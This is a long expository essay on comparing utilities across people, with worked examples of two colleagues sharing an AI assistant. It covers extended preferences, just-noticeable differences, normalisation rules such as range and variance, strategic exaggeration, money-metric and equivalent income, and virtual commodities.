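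List then adds an observable sign of utility, which we measure the same way for everybody. It might be facial expression, heartbeat, neural activity, or how spontaneously someone picks one option over another. A sign of how well off people are in a given state would let us compare levels, and a sign of how much a switch between states affects them would let us compare gains.

Suppose a brain scan responds to switches between policies, and gives the same reading when Ana goes from C to A as when Ben goes from A to C. Ana's gain is 10 on her scale and Ben's is 5 on his. If equal readings mean equal gains, then k is 2 and the assistant should choose B. But a critic could reject that assumption and insist that k is 20, and that each unit of utility affects Ben's reading only a tenth as much as it affects Ana's. The critic's theory fits every choice and every scan equally well, and it makes C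 the best policy. The economist William Stanley Jevons noted in the nineteenth century that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that if it were so in every respect, nobody could ever discover the difference.

List describes three possible attitudes to the assumption that utility shows itself in the same way in everyone. A realist thinks the assumption is true, perhaps because utility is reducible to physical states. Harsanyi and the philosopher Ilmar Waldner defended it as good scientific method, arguing that we should not postulate a hidden difference between people who are alike in every observable respect. Donald Davidson replied that in such cases there is no scientific reason to postulate anything, so equality is no better supported than inequality.

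List compares the problem to translation. W. V. Quine argued that if a speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, the evidence can't establish whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Translators choose the simpler reading. List thinks utility comparisons can likewise be possible even though the evidence alone doesn't determine them. He distinguishes this limit on the evidence from the further claim that there is no fact about which comparison is correct, which would make the comparisons indeterminate.

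The appeal to simplicity is strongest when two people are alike. Harsanyi applied it to people with similar preferences and expressive reactions, whereas Ana and Ben want opposite things. Ben's family may also have taught him never to complain, in which case his calm face would be poor evidence of how he feels. We could check his heart rate or brain activity instead, but that assumes these relate to feelings in the same way in everyone. The assumption is more credible the closer the measurement is to whatever produces the feeling. Robbins's visitor has a much weaker case, because he has to assume a tenfold difference that leaves no trace.

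People rely on the same assumption when they make these comparisons themselves. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1995 that we compare other people by simulation, and that this method is reliable. Rossi's *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* examines the claim of reliability. In a simulation, Ana imagines having Ben's tastes and circumstances and notices how she reacts. But she still reacts with her own mind, so the result is accurate only if Ben's feelings are about as strong as hers would be.

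A different objection is that wellbeing may not consist in feelings at all. Pivato mentions a happy slave and a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. Even if the slave feels happier, many people would deny that the slave is better off, and a more accurate brain scan wouldn't change their minds.

### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

Harsanyi hoped to make comparisons between people while still relying on preferences. In a proposal dating back to 1953, he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person, complete with that person's preferences. This observer needs extended preferences, which rank alternatives such as being Ana, with Ana's tastes, under A and being Ben, with Ben's tastes, under B.

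These preferences would supply the missing unit. Suppose being Ana under C counts as 0 for the observer and being Ana under A counts as 10. The observer adopts Ana's preferences when comparing her possible lives, so being Ana under B counts as 5. The observer judges being Ben under C to be as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of being Ana under A and a 10% chance of being Ana under C, which puts being Ben under C at 9. For being Ben under A, the equivalent gamble has only a 10% chance of being Ana under A, which puts it at 1. Policy B lies four fifths of the way from A to C on Ben's scale, so being Ben under B counts as 7.4.

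| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Being Ben | 1 | 7.4 | 9 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

The observer would rather be Ana under policy A than Ben under policy B, but chooses B when they don't know which person they will be. Ben's 5 points have become 8, so k is 8/5, or 1.6.

Greaves and Lederman argue that Ana can coherently prefer being Ben, even though she knows that she could not possibly be him. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who once noticed that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar without realising that it was he. He straightened the bag because he came to believe "I am making a mess", which is a different belief from "John Perry is making a mess". Preferences can be first-personal in the same way, and people can prefer things that they know to be impossible for them. Greaves and Lederman reject treating an extended preference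 as a belief about who is better off, because comparisons would then no longer rest on preferences.

A greater difficulty is that observers may disagree. If another observer put Ben under C at only 5, being Ben under B would be worth 4.2 and k would be 0.8, so policy A would win. Kopec and Wang had their students try something similar by ranking each group member's favourite snack from the point of view of the person who would eat it. In their worked example, Cade, a vegan, getting a snack bar ranks above Ash, who avoids carbohydrates, getting cheese. According to the slides, comparisons are unproblematic if everyone in the group can make such rankings, including for lotteries, and they all agree.

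Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would ultimately coincide. One argument is that preferences have causes. Anyone with Ana's genes and upbringing would want what Ana wants, so if we include these causes in the description of each life, people seem to have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replies that the argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Ana's upbringing may be part of the life that Ben is considering, but his own upbringing still shapes how he ranks it, so two people can rank the same pair of fully described lives differently.

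If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and this leads back to Arrow's theorem. In the companion paper, Greaves and Lederman recommend rules that violate his independence condition. Their main objection is a trilemma, which concerns how comparisons based on extended preferences could fit the preference-satisfaction theory:

- The comparisons may fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if everybody's view of Ana's possible lives counts, the others could outvote her.
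- There may be very few comparisons. This would happen if a comparison required everyone's agreement.
- Otherwise the theory has to accept a holistic connection between preferences and wellbeing that lacks any independent foundation, which Greaves and Lederman find deeply unattractive.

Hausman had a simpler objection. Someone might prefer to be Ana because her life is nobler, even though she is worse off, so the preference is no guide to wellbeing. If they prefer to be Ana because she is better off, they have already made the comparison that the preference was supposed to explain. This seems decisive against using extended preferences as a foundation for such comparisons, but they could still be evidence, as an informed person's judgement is.

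### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive counts the same for everybody. Using this unit doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Suppose going from C to A is twenty just noticeable improvements for Ana, going from A to C is thirty for Ben, and the steps are evenly spaced along each person's utility scale. Policy A then scores 20 steps, B scores 34 (10 for Ana and 24 for Ben), and C scores 30, so the assistant chooses B.

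More recently, Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa derived this kind of weighting from axioms. They assume that society, too, has a threshold below which it treats two allocations as equally good. They also assume that if two allocations differ only in what one person gets, society prefers one of them exactly when that person does. A change that Ana can barely notice and a change that Ben can barely notice must therefore both just reach society's threshold. The two changes count equally, so each person's weight is inversely proportional to their smallest noticeable difference.

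The usual objection is that people who notice more do not necessarily feel more. Suppose Ben learns to detect differences half as large as before but enjoys everything exactly as much as he did. His thirty steps become sixty, so policy C scores 60 against 58 for B, and the assistant switches to C. By the same reasoning, a trained wine taster would have a stronger claim to good wine than someone who simply loves it. A follower of Edgeworth can reply that the relevant steps are steps in pleasure, not in the stimulus that causes it. But then it is unclear how to count them, and the claim that Ana's smallest pleasure equals Ben's needs support of a kind Robbins thought impossible. Argenziano and Gilboa's axioms don't provide that support, because the axiom that ties society's threshold to each person's is itself a moral premise.

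### Approximate comparisons

Pivato ranks people's situations by wellbeing without using a precise unit, and allows many pairs to remain unranked. Each situation combines a psychological type, which includes personality, beliefs and desires, with a physical state, which includes health and wealth. The ranking has to satisfy two axioms. First, when two situations involve the same psychological type, the ranking follows that type's own preferences. Second, for any situation that one type could be in, every other type has at least one physical state that is at least as good and one that is at least as bad, though these may be extreme.

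Pivato argues that people can make some comparisons of this sort because they already compare their own past, present and future selves. Someone may correctly judge that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager, even though her personality has changed a great deal. People also choose between future selves when they decide whether to get an education, enter therapy or take an addictive drug. Ana may resemble some of her colleagues more than she resembles herself at fifteen, so if she can compare herself with her younger self, it would be odd if she could never compare herself with a colleague. Pivato also considers a wider system built from such judgements, in which each person compares only people who are psychologically similar to them, and chains of overlapping comparisons connect dissimilar people.

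This argument relies partly on memory, which connects Ana to her teenage self but not to Ben. Memories of past feelings can also be wrong, and the errors could add up over a long chain. Pivato's axioms do not remove these doubts, because they assume that some comparisons are possible. He leaves open whether the ranking has gaps because we don't know the complete ranking or because there is no fact about who is better off in those cases.

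Rough comparisons are often enough. Pivato mentions transfers from the very rich to the very poor, disaster relief, and quarantining a few people to save millions from a plague. Rough comparisons are least useful when people's circumstances are similar, as with two colleagues who share an assistant. If Ana and Ben are both healthy and reasonably content, the ranking may well not show which of them gains more. It might show this if Ben's asthma gets worse whenever policy A forces him to work late.

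### What better prediction would add

Suppose an AI system could predict every choice Ana and Ben would make, including choices among lotteries nobody will ever offer them. It would then have all the choice evidence in List's thought experiment, and that evidence still wouldn't determine k. The system might store both people's utilities on one numerical scale, but the relation between the two sets of utilities would come from how its designers built it.

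Some models of choice produce a common unit for comparing people by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. On that assumption, someone who picks B over C 95 times out of 100 has a stronger preference for B than someone who picks it 60 times. This resembles counting noticeable differences and has the same weakness, because people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them.

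The system could also predict what people would say. It might find that Ana and Ben would each claim to gain more, which would leave the disagreement Robbins described unresolved. It could predict many people's extended preferences and find out how widely they agree. Wide agreement among well-informed people would be some evidence about k, at least if they were judging wellbeing rather than something else, such as nobility.

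Ordinary facts would probably help most in practice. Much of our uncertainty about who gains more is uncertainty about what will happen to people, such as whether policy A would make Ben work late and how badly he would then sleep. Better predictions would reduce this uncertainty, so rough comparisons would settle more cases.

Whether a very good predictor could make more than rough comparisons depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists of feelings, a system that could infer Ana's and Ben's feelings from their behaviour and physiology would have evidence about k. Accurate predictions would not confirm that equal readings mean equal feelings, because the critic who says that k is 20 predicts the same readings. But knowledge of how brains produce feelings might make the critic's theory much harder to believe. If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, complete knowledge of both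 brains would reveal every detail of Ana's and Ben's preferences but would not determine Ben's unit.

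## Scaling rules that give each person or theory an equal say

A designer who can't discover Ben's unit can still choose one, using a rule that treats Ana's and Ben's numbers the same way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six such rules. Each rule measures how widely a person's utilities, or a moral theory's choice-worthiness scores, spread over the options. It then rescales the numbers so that every person or theory has the same spread.

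Let u₁, …, uₙ be one party's utilities for n options, with mean m and median M. The six rules equalise the following quantities:

- Range: the gap between the best and the worst option, max u − min u.
- Max-mean: the gap between the best option and the average, max u − m.
- Mean-min: the gap between the average and the worst option, m − min u.
- Variance: the average squared distance from the mean, (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − m)². To equalise it, we divide each party's numbers by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
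- Mean absolute deviation from the median: (1/n) Σ |uᵢ − M|.
- Mean absolute difference: the average gap between two options picked at random, (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|.

Range normalisation is the zero-one rule that Hausman thought preference theorists had to use. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, and compared it to counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sen had mentioned a version of mean-min, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned max-mean, both to argue that the zero-one rule was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the other three rules and favour variance normalisation.

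For Ana and Ben's original policies, policy B wins under every rule. Range normalisation multiplies Ben's numbers by 2 relative to Ana's, variance normalisation by 1.89, and the other rules by between 1.67 and 2.5, all within the range in which B wins.

### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose Mia and Tom must choose one of four options, A, B, C and D. Mia's utilities for them are 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Tom's are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both sets of utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. The sums are 1 for A, 1.05 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, so B wins.

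Variance normalisation divides each person's numbers by the standard deviation of those numbers. Mia's mean is 1.05/4 = 0.2625. The squared distances from it are 0.544 for A, 0.045 for B, and 0.069 each for C and D. They average 0.182, so her standard deviation is 0.426. Tom's mean is 0.5, and each option is 0.5 away from it, so his standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing turns Mia's numbers into 2.35, 0.12, 0 and 0, and Tom's into 0, 2, 2 and 0. The sums are 2.35, 2.12, 2 and 0, so A wins.

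Mia cares almost only about one option, so her utilities have a smaller variance than Tom's. The rule scales them up to compensate. In general, A beats B if one of Mia's units counts for more than 1.053 of Tom's.

| Rule | Mia's spread | Tom's spread | Mia's weight relative to Tom's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Max-mean | 0.738 | 0.5 | 0.68 | B |
| Mean-min | 0.263 | 0.5 | 1.90 | A |
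| Variance (standard deviations shown) | 0.426 | 0.5 | 1.17 | A |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.263 | 0.5 | 1.90 | A |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.381 | 0.5 | 1.31 | A |

### Two definitions of equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness with the "principle of equal say". If a decision-maker has equal credence in two theories, the theories should in some sense have equal influence on the decision. They mostly discuss theories but think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

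Max-mean and mean-min do badly by this standard. If one party has utilities 1, 1, 1 and 0 and another has the opposite preferences, 0, 0, 0 and 1, max-mean gives the first party three times the second's weight, because the first party's best options are closer to its average. Mean-min does the reverse. The other four rules give both parties the same weight.

The objection to range normalisation is that it gives too much weight to theories that put nearly every option into one of two classes. Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If we equalise the ranges over every option she might ever face, a lie is as bad on the absolutist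 theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's advantage, because most options have similar values on the utilitarian theory, which makes its variance small for its range. How much this helps depends on how common the extreme options are.

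Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define equal say in two ways, one of which is geometric. If each of the four options has its own axis, Mia's utilities are a point in four-dimensional space. A party that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, and its point lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, so we can measure a party's say by its distance from this line. The shortest straight-line distance is √(Σ(uᵢ − m)²), where m is the party's mean utility. This equals the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options. Parties therefore have an equal say when their utilities have equal variance.

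A critic can measure distance differently. If we add up the gaps along all four axes, Mia is 1.05 from the line and Tom is 2. Equalising these distances amounts to equalising the mean absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, Mia and Tom are both 0.5 from the line, and equalising distances measured this way amounts to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct. It has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions in the space alike, but it is unclear why that should matter to Mia or Tom.

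The other definition comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election, if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose a decision-maker raises her credence by a tiny amount p in a theory that prefers A to B by d, without knowing what the rest of her credences favour. If the other theories together favour B, the extra credence changes the decision only when their margin is less than about p × d. Small margins are about equally likely, so the chance of changing the decision is proportional to d. If we average this chance over all pairs of options and make the average equal across theories, we equalise the theories' mean absolute differences.

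But theories also differ in how much they gain by changing a decision. The gain is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs is twice the variance, so equalising expected gains leads to variance normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural and favour variance partly because it is the only rule that both definitions can support.

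A critic can also reject this argument's assumptions. The proof measures gains in a unit that the rule itself creates. It also assumes that the decision-maker's other credences favour no option in advance, and that each option's availability is independent of the others'. An assistant's designer often knows more than this. If the designer knows that most users want A, a little extra weight for someone who wants B will hardly ever change the outcome, so equal variances won't give that person equal influence.

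### One choice or all choices

So far we have mostly scaled Mia's and Tom's numbers within one choice, which is called narrow scaling. Broad scaling sets one scale across all the choices a party might face, as in Sophie's case. Narrow scaling can produce cycles, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show with three theories, R, S and T.

| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
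| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only A and B are available, any narrow rule must give each theory's preferred option the same lead over the other, so the option preferred by theories with more total credence wins. R and T prefer B, which beats A by 0.7 to 0.3. In a choice between B and C, R and S prefer C, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But between A and C, S and T prefer A, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. This is Condorcet's cycle with credences in place of voters. If we instead scale the theories once over all three options, they have equal spreads, and the weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C. The decision-maker then ranks C above B and B above A, whichever options are available.

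With two equally weighted people, narrow scaling turns every disagreement over two options into a tie. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether Ana or Ben gets a quiet desk, and which of them takes leave in August. On their own scales, Ana gains 9 from the desk and 1 from the leave, while Ben gains 2 and 8. Narrow scaling produces a tie in both choices. If we scale across both choices together, each person's range is 10, so Ana gets the desk and Ben gets the leave.

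Broad scaling can thus recognise that one choice matters more to a party than another. A decision about whether to lie may have low stakes for a utilitarian and high stakes for a Kantian. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad scaling mainly for this reason. MacAskill and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, tentatively prefer narrow scaling, partly because nobody can tell where an option falls among all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they aim to say which decision is correct, whether or not anyone can work it out. An assistant that has to act needs a scale it can calculate, such as one based on the choices its users typically face.

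### Changing the list of options

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule for ranking lotteries that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer requires the group ranking to ignore how strong people's preferences are. The original condition would prevent the rule from measuring that strength in its common unit, the difference in utility between each person's best and worst options.

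The scale depends on which options are on the list, so changing the list can change the winner. Suppose Mia and Tom discover a fifth option, E, which nobody would choose. Mia gives it 0, but Tom dreads it and gives it −1. His range doubles, so range normalisation halves the weight of his preferences among the other four options, including his preference for B over A. A now scores 1.5 and B scores 1.05, so the choice switches from B to A.

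Under variance normalisation, listing an option twice can change which option wins. Suppose that, instead of adding E, someone lists A as two options that differ only in their file names. Mia's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Tom's falls to 0.490. Each version of A now scores 2.07, and B wins with 2.14. MacAskill and colleagues respond that we should have given every option a size from the start. If A has a size of one quarter, each duplicate gets one eighth, and the variance stays the same. This solves the problem if someone can justify the sizes. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation, which needs no sizes.

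Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked with the three authors on these rules. His *Intertheoretic utility comparison* takes the options to be an AI agent's policies, which are complete plans for what to do in each situation. Each utility function scores a policy by its expected utility. Armstrong reports that they found no rule that was "clearly superior in every way". To his surprise, range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest, had the best formal properties. It was the only one of the five rules he compared that gave opposite preferences equal weight and ignored both duplicates and details that no party cares about.

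Variance normalisation fails the test about irrelevant details. Suppose the agent will see the colour of the ink in a document before it acts, and nobody cares about the colour. Its policies can now prescribe one action for blue ink and another for black. A randomly chosen policy will often combine a good action with a bad one, so more policies get middling scores and the variance falls. If the document concerns a matter that affects only Ana, only her variance falls, so she gets more weight in everything else the agent does. Range normalisation gives the same weights as before, because the ink does not change the value of the best or worst policy.

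Armstrong was nevertheless most attracted to max-mean, because an agent's job is to improve on what random behaviour would achieve. He saw no clear reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale, and he worried that letting it do so would invite extortion. Option E illustrates this, since anyone who could add a terrible threat to the list would reduce Tom's say.

Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) replaces random behaviour with a random dictator. It scales each party's utilities so that one unit is the gap between getting its way for certain and letting a randomly chosen party decide. This avoids the problem with duplicates, but it favours majorities. Suppose nine parties want one thing and a tenth wants the opposite, and each gives 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other. Under a random dictator, each of the nine expects 0.9, a gap of 0.1, while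 the tenth expects 0.1, a gap of 0.9. Dividing by these gaps gives each majority party nine times the tenth party's weight, so together the nine outweigh it by 81 to 1.

A commenter on the same post described a problem with fixing the scale before the facts are known. Suppose an agent scales several theories while unsure how large the universe is. Under total utilitarianism, the value at stake grows with the number of lives, so the agent would devote almost all its efforts to that theory if the universe turned out to be much larger than expected, and almost none if it turned out to be small. Armstrong considered using a separate scale for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes than in small ones.

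### Exaggeration

Scaling prevents the simplest kind of exaggeration. If Ana multiplies all her numbers by ten, every rule cancels the change. But she can still misreport how her options compare.

Suppose Mia joins Ana and Ben in choosing among the original three policies. After range normalisation, Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, Ben's are 0, 0.8 and 1, and Mia's are 0.85, 1 and 0. Policy B wins with 2.3, against 1.85 for A and 1 for C. If Ana claims that B is worth nothing to her, B drops to 1.8 and A, her favourite, wins. Abram Demski's *Comparing Utilities*, a survey of ways to combine utilities, suggests that strategic users of range normalisation would eventually score every option as either 0 or 1. If they couldn't lie, they would have an incentive to become people who really valued every option that way.

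Variance normalisation penalises this tactic, because pushing numbers to the extremes increases their variance. With honest reports, B still wins. If Ana reports 1, 0 and 0, the rule shrinks her numbers, and B keeps a narrow lead over A, 4.12 to 4.05. But Ana can make A win by ranking B last and claiming that C, which has no chance of winning, is halfway between B and A. Her reported utilities are now 1, 0 and 0.5, which have the same variance as her honest ones, and A beats B by 4.38 to 4.12.

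Ana's lie works because she knows the contest is between A and B. Demski reports that variance normalisation makes honesty the best strategy if everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. He also passes on a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that real voters' beliefs differ too much for this to be realistic. Demski came to think that range normalisation was probably better in practice. Armstrong argues more generally that any rule of this kind will sometimes reward a lie, unless it makes one party a dictator or picks options that are worse for everybody. A designer could base the scale on users' past behaviour instead of their reports, but users who know this can change how they behave.

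### Mild preferences and urgent needs

Equal say is most questionable when people's stakes seem very unequal. Suppose Ben barely cares which of the three policies is chosen, while Ana's working life depends on the result. All six rules ignore this difference. Under these rules, a person's influence also jumps from none to a full say when they go from complete indifference to the faintest preference.

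The rules can also work against people in need, because each urgent need counts for less when a person has several. Suppose Ana wants only a soundproofed room from the housing association, while Ben's heating, stairs and damp walls all need urgent repairs. If we scale over everything the association might repair this year, soundproofing takes up Ana's whole range, but each of Ben's repairs takes up only a third of his. When the association can afford just one job this month, soundproofing beats heating by 1 to 0.33. Variance normalisation, with every combination of repairs equally likely, raises the score for each of Ben's repairs to 0.58 of the score for Ana's soundproofing, which still wins.

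A defender can reply that equal say is a standard of fairness, not a measure of wellbeing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims for a scaling rule. It might describe how much is really at stake for each party, set the true comparison aside so that someone with extremely strong preferences doesn't dominate everyone else, or provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is any guide to real comparisons, but agree that it matters for the other two aims. On the defender's view, Ben's mild preferences don't count against giving him an equal say, just as citizens who care little about an election's result still get an equal vote.

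I think this reply works for some decisions between people. If the stakes are modest for both of them, Ana and Ben could reasonably agree to have an equal say over a shared assistant, just as they might agree to take turns. Neither has to prove how much they care or can win by having grander wishes. The reply is much weaker for the housing association. Few people think a fair way to allocate repairs would ignore Ben's lungs, so a defender of equal say would have to limit it to what remains after urgent needs are met.

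Moral theories have no claim to fair treatment, so the better argument for giving them an equal say is neutrality. A developer who has equal credence in the outcome theory and the promise theory would not want an arbitrary choice of numbers to make one of them settle every decision. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which they call variance voting, only for theories whose stakes can't be compared, and researchers have since tried it in trained agents. If the stakes can be compared, and far more is at stake on the promise theory than on the outcome theory, a developer who scales the two to equal variance discards information that should affect the decision.

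## Common units taken from outside people's preferences

A designer who doesn't want to give everyone an equal say regardless of their stakes could look for a shared reference point for comparing Ana and Ben, as the glass of water was for the two thermometers. Money is the obvious candidate. If Ana and Ben each say how much they would pay for a change, both answers are in dollars.

Adding up these amounts makes sense if utility is quasilinear in money. A person's utility is then the number of dollars they have plus the dollar value of everything else, so each extra dollar adds 1 to their utility, however many they already have. Ana's choices could confirm that an extra dollar always matters the same amount to her, but we would still have to assume that her dollar matters as much as Ben's.

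Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use willingness to pay to train language models. Ordinary comparisons record only which of two answers a rater prefers, so correcting dangerous medical advice counts for no more than correcting a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for over 25,000 pairs. They assume quasilinear utility, but they also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Dollars are therefore the unit for comparing judgements by the same rater, while comparisons between raters rely on variance normalisation. Whitfill and Slocum say they are estimating the developer's preference, not aggregating preferences across people.

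Dollars are most misleading as a measure of benefit across people when incomes differ. Suppose an AI booking system has one specialist appointment left, and a rich patient offers 300 dollars for it while a poor patient offers 30. The rich patient earns 200,000 dollars a year and the poor patient earns 10,000, so their offers are 0.15% and 0.3% of their yearly incomes. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the poor patient gains about twice as much from the appointment. But this correction assumes that equal percentages of income matter equally to both patients, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

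If a poor patient has an appointment that a rich patient wants, the system could let the rich patient buy it for 100 dollars. Both would prefer this to the poor patient keeping the appointment, so the system wouldn't need to compare how much each would benefit from it. If no money changes hands, the rich patient's larger offer doesn't show that giving them the appointment does more good.

### Money-metric utility

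Economists also use money to measure a person's whole situation. *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2018) defines money-metric utility as the lowest income with which a person could buy, at fixed reference prices, something they like at least as much as what they have now.

Suppose Ana drinks only coffee and has ten cups a week, while Ben drinks only tea and has twelve. If the reference prices are 3 dollars for coffee and 2 for tea, Ana's money-metric utility is 30 and Ben's is 24. If we swap the prices, Ana's is 20 and Ben's is 36. Both sets of prices respect each person's preferences, but Ana ranks as better off under the first and Ben under the second. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) explains that the researcher sets these prices and so determines how people compare. Using separate prices for each person doesn't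 help, because *Interpersonal comparisons by means of money metric utilities* (Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer, 2019) shows that this violates several popular fairness principles.

The best-known objection comes from Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who showed in 1988 that adding up money metrics can count against transfers from rich to poor. Suppose two people have the same tastes, and the richer one gives the poorer one a case of wine. The richer person's money-metric utility falls by 100 dollars. The poorer person, who needs groceries more than wine, gains only 20 dollars, so the total falls by 80. In similar examples, the loss can be any number of times larger than the gain, so only rules that give the poorer person absolute priority, such as maximin, rank every such transfer as an improvement.

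Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed. Bosmans and colleagues reply that the transfer causes a real loss, because the wine has gone to someone who values it less. Both people would be better off if the poorer one sold it back for 50 dollars. Bosmans and colleagues therefore require a social ranking to favour only those transfers from rich to poor that preserve efficiency. They combine this with four other conditions to derive a social ranking based on money metrics, which can still give extra weight to the poor. This answers the objection about transfers, but Bosmans and colleagues acknowledge that the reference prices remain a value judgement.

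### Equivalent income

Some things that matter to people have no price. Ben can't buy healthy lungs, for example. Equivalent income extends the money metric to such things. It is the income that, combined with reference levels of health and other non-income goods, would be just as good for a person as their actual situation. In *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, Fleurbaey (2008) computes it by starting with the person's ordinary income and adding or subtracting amounts they would be willing to pay. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* applies the measure to European survey data, combining income with health, unemployment, housing quality, crime and the environment.

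Suppose Ana and Ben both earn 30,000 dollars a year and have moderate asthma. Ana would give up 10,000 dollars a year for perfect health, and Ben would give up 2,000. With perfect health as the reference, her equivalent income is 20,000 and his is 28,000, so Ana is worse off. But if the reference is severe asthma, equivalent income is current income plus the extra income that would make up for getting worse. If Ana would need 15,000 and Ben 3,000, their equivalent incomes are 45,000 and 33,000, so Ben is worse off.

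The main objection is that these comparisons depend on the chosen reference level. Perfect health is a plausible choice, because two healthy people can then be compared by income alone. The right reference level is less clear for things such as family life or free time.

Equivalent income also has the problem of adaptive preferences. If Ben would pay little for better health only because he has grown used to being ill, he counts as better off than Ana on this measure. Schokkaert, Van de Voorde and colleagues, who estimated equivalent incomes from a French survey, present the measure as a way to respect people's trade-offs between income and health without measuring happiness. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks happiness is the wrong thing to compare, but it leaves no way to detect that Ben has resigned himself to being ill.

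### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines generalise measuring utility in money. They describe social states by at least two continuous quantities, such as amounts of goods or the probabilities of different outcomes. A virtual commodity is a family of transformations φₜ of these states, where φₜ(x) is the state x with t more of the commodity. Adding zero leaves the state unchanged, so φ₀(x) = x. Adding t and then s has the same effect as adding t + s at once, so φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₜ₊ₛ(x). Some additions or subtractions may not be feasible.

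Money fits this description, with φₜ adding t dollars. But a virtual commodity doesn't have to be something people can own. For example, the transformation φₜ(x) = eᵗx multiplies every quantity in the state by eᵗ, so each added unit of the commodity makes everything about 2.7 times as large.

A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if adding t of it always raises u by exactly t:

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

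We can then measure Ben's gain from a change by the amount of the commodity that would be just as good for him. This works only if more of the commodity is always better for him and adding the same amount to two states never changes which he prefers. Money fails the second condition if Ben would choose a short commute over a large garden when poor, but the garden when rich.

Caradonna and Raines prove that any commodity that meets both conditions is a unit for some utility function representing the person's preferences. Conversely, every smooth utility function without flat points has such a unit. Two functions that represent the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant. For example, u and 2u don't share one, because whatever raises u by t raises 2u by 2t.

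In this theory, several people's utilities are comparable if the same virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. The transformations are defined without reference to anyone's preferences, so they can serve as a common unit, like the glass of water.

### Testing for a common unit

Caradonna and Raines use the gradients of utility functions to check whether the utilities share a unit. A gradient lists how fast a utility function rises as each quantity in the state increases. There is no common unit if, at some state, everyone's gradients can be weighted so that they sum to zero, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative. If no state has such weights, a common unit exists, given a mild regularity condition.

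Adding a small amount of a common unit must raise every person's utility at a rate of 1. Any weighted average of these rates must then also be 1, but it would be 0 if the gradients, weighted the same way, cancelled out. For example, u and 2u have gradients g and 2g, and the weights 2 and −1 give 2g − 2g = 0, so u and 2u have no common unit.

To apply the test to Ana and Ben, let the states be lotteries over their three policies. Policy A has probability p, C has probability q, and B has the rest. Ana's expected utility is 5 + 5p − 5q, with gradient (5, −5), and Ben's is 4 − 4p + q, with gradient (−4, 1). The first entries cancel only if Ana's weight is 4/9, and the second only if it is 1/6. No weights cancel both, so a common unit exists. One unit is a shift of 40 percentage points of probability from A to B and 60 from C to B. For example, replacing a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of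 C with B for certain raises Ana's utility from 4 to 5 and Ben's from 3 to 4.

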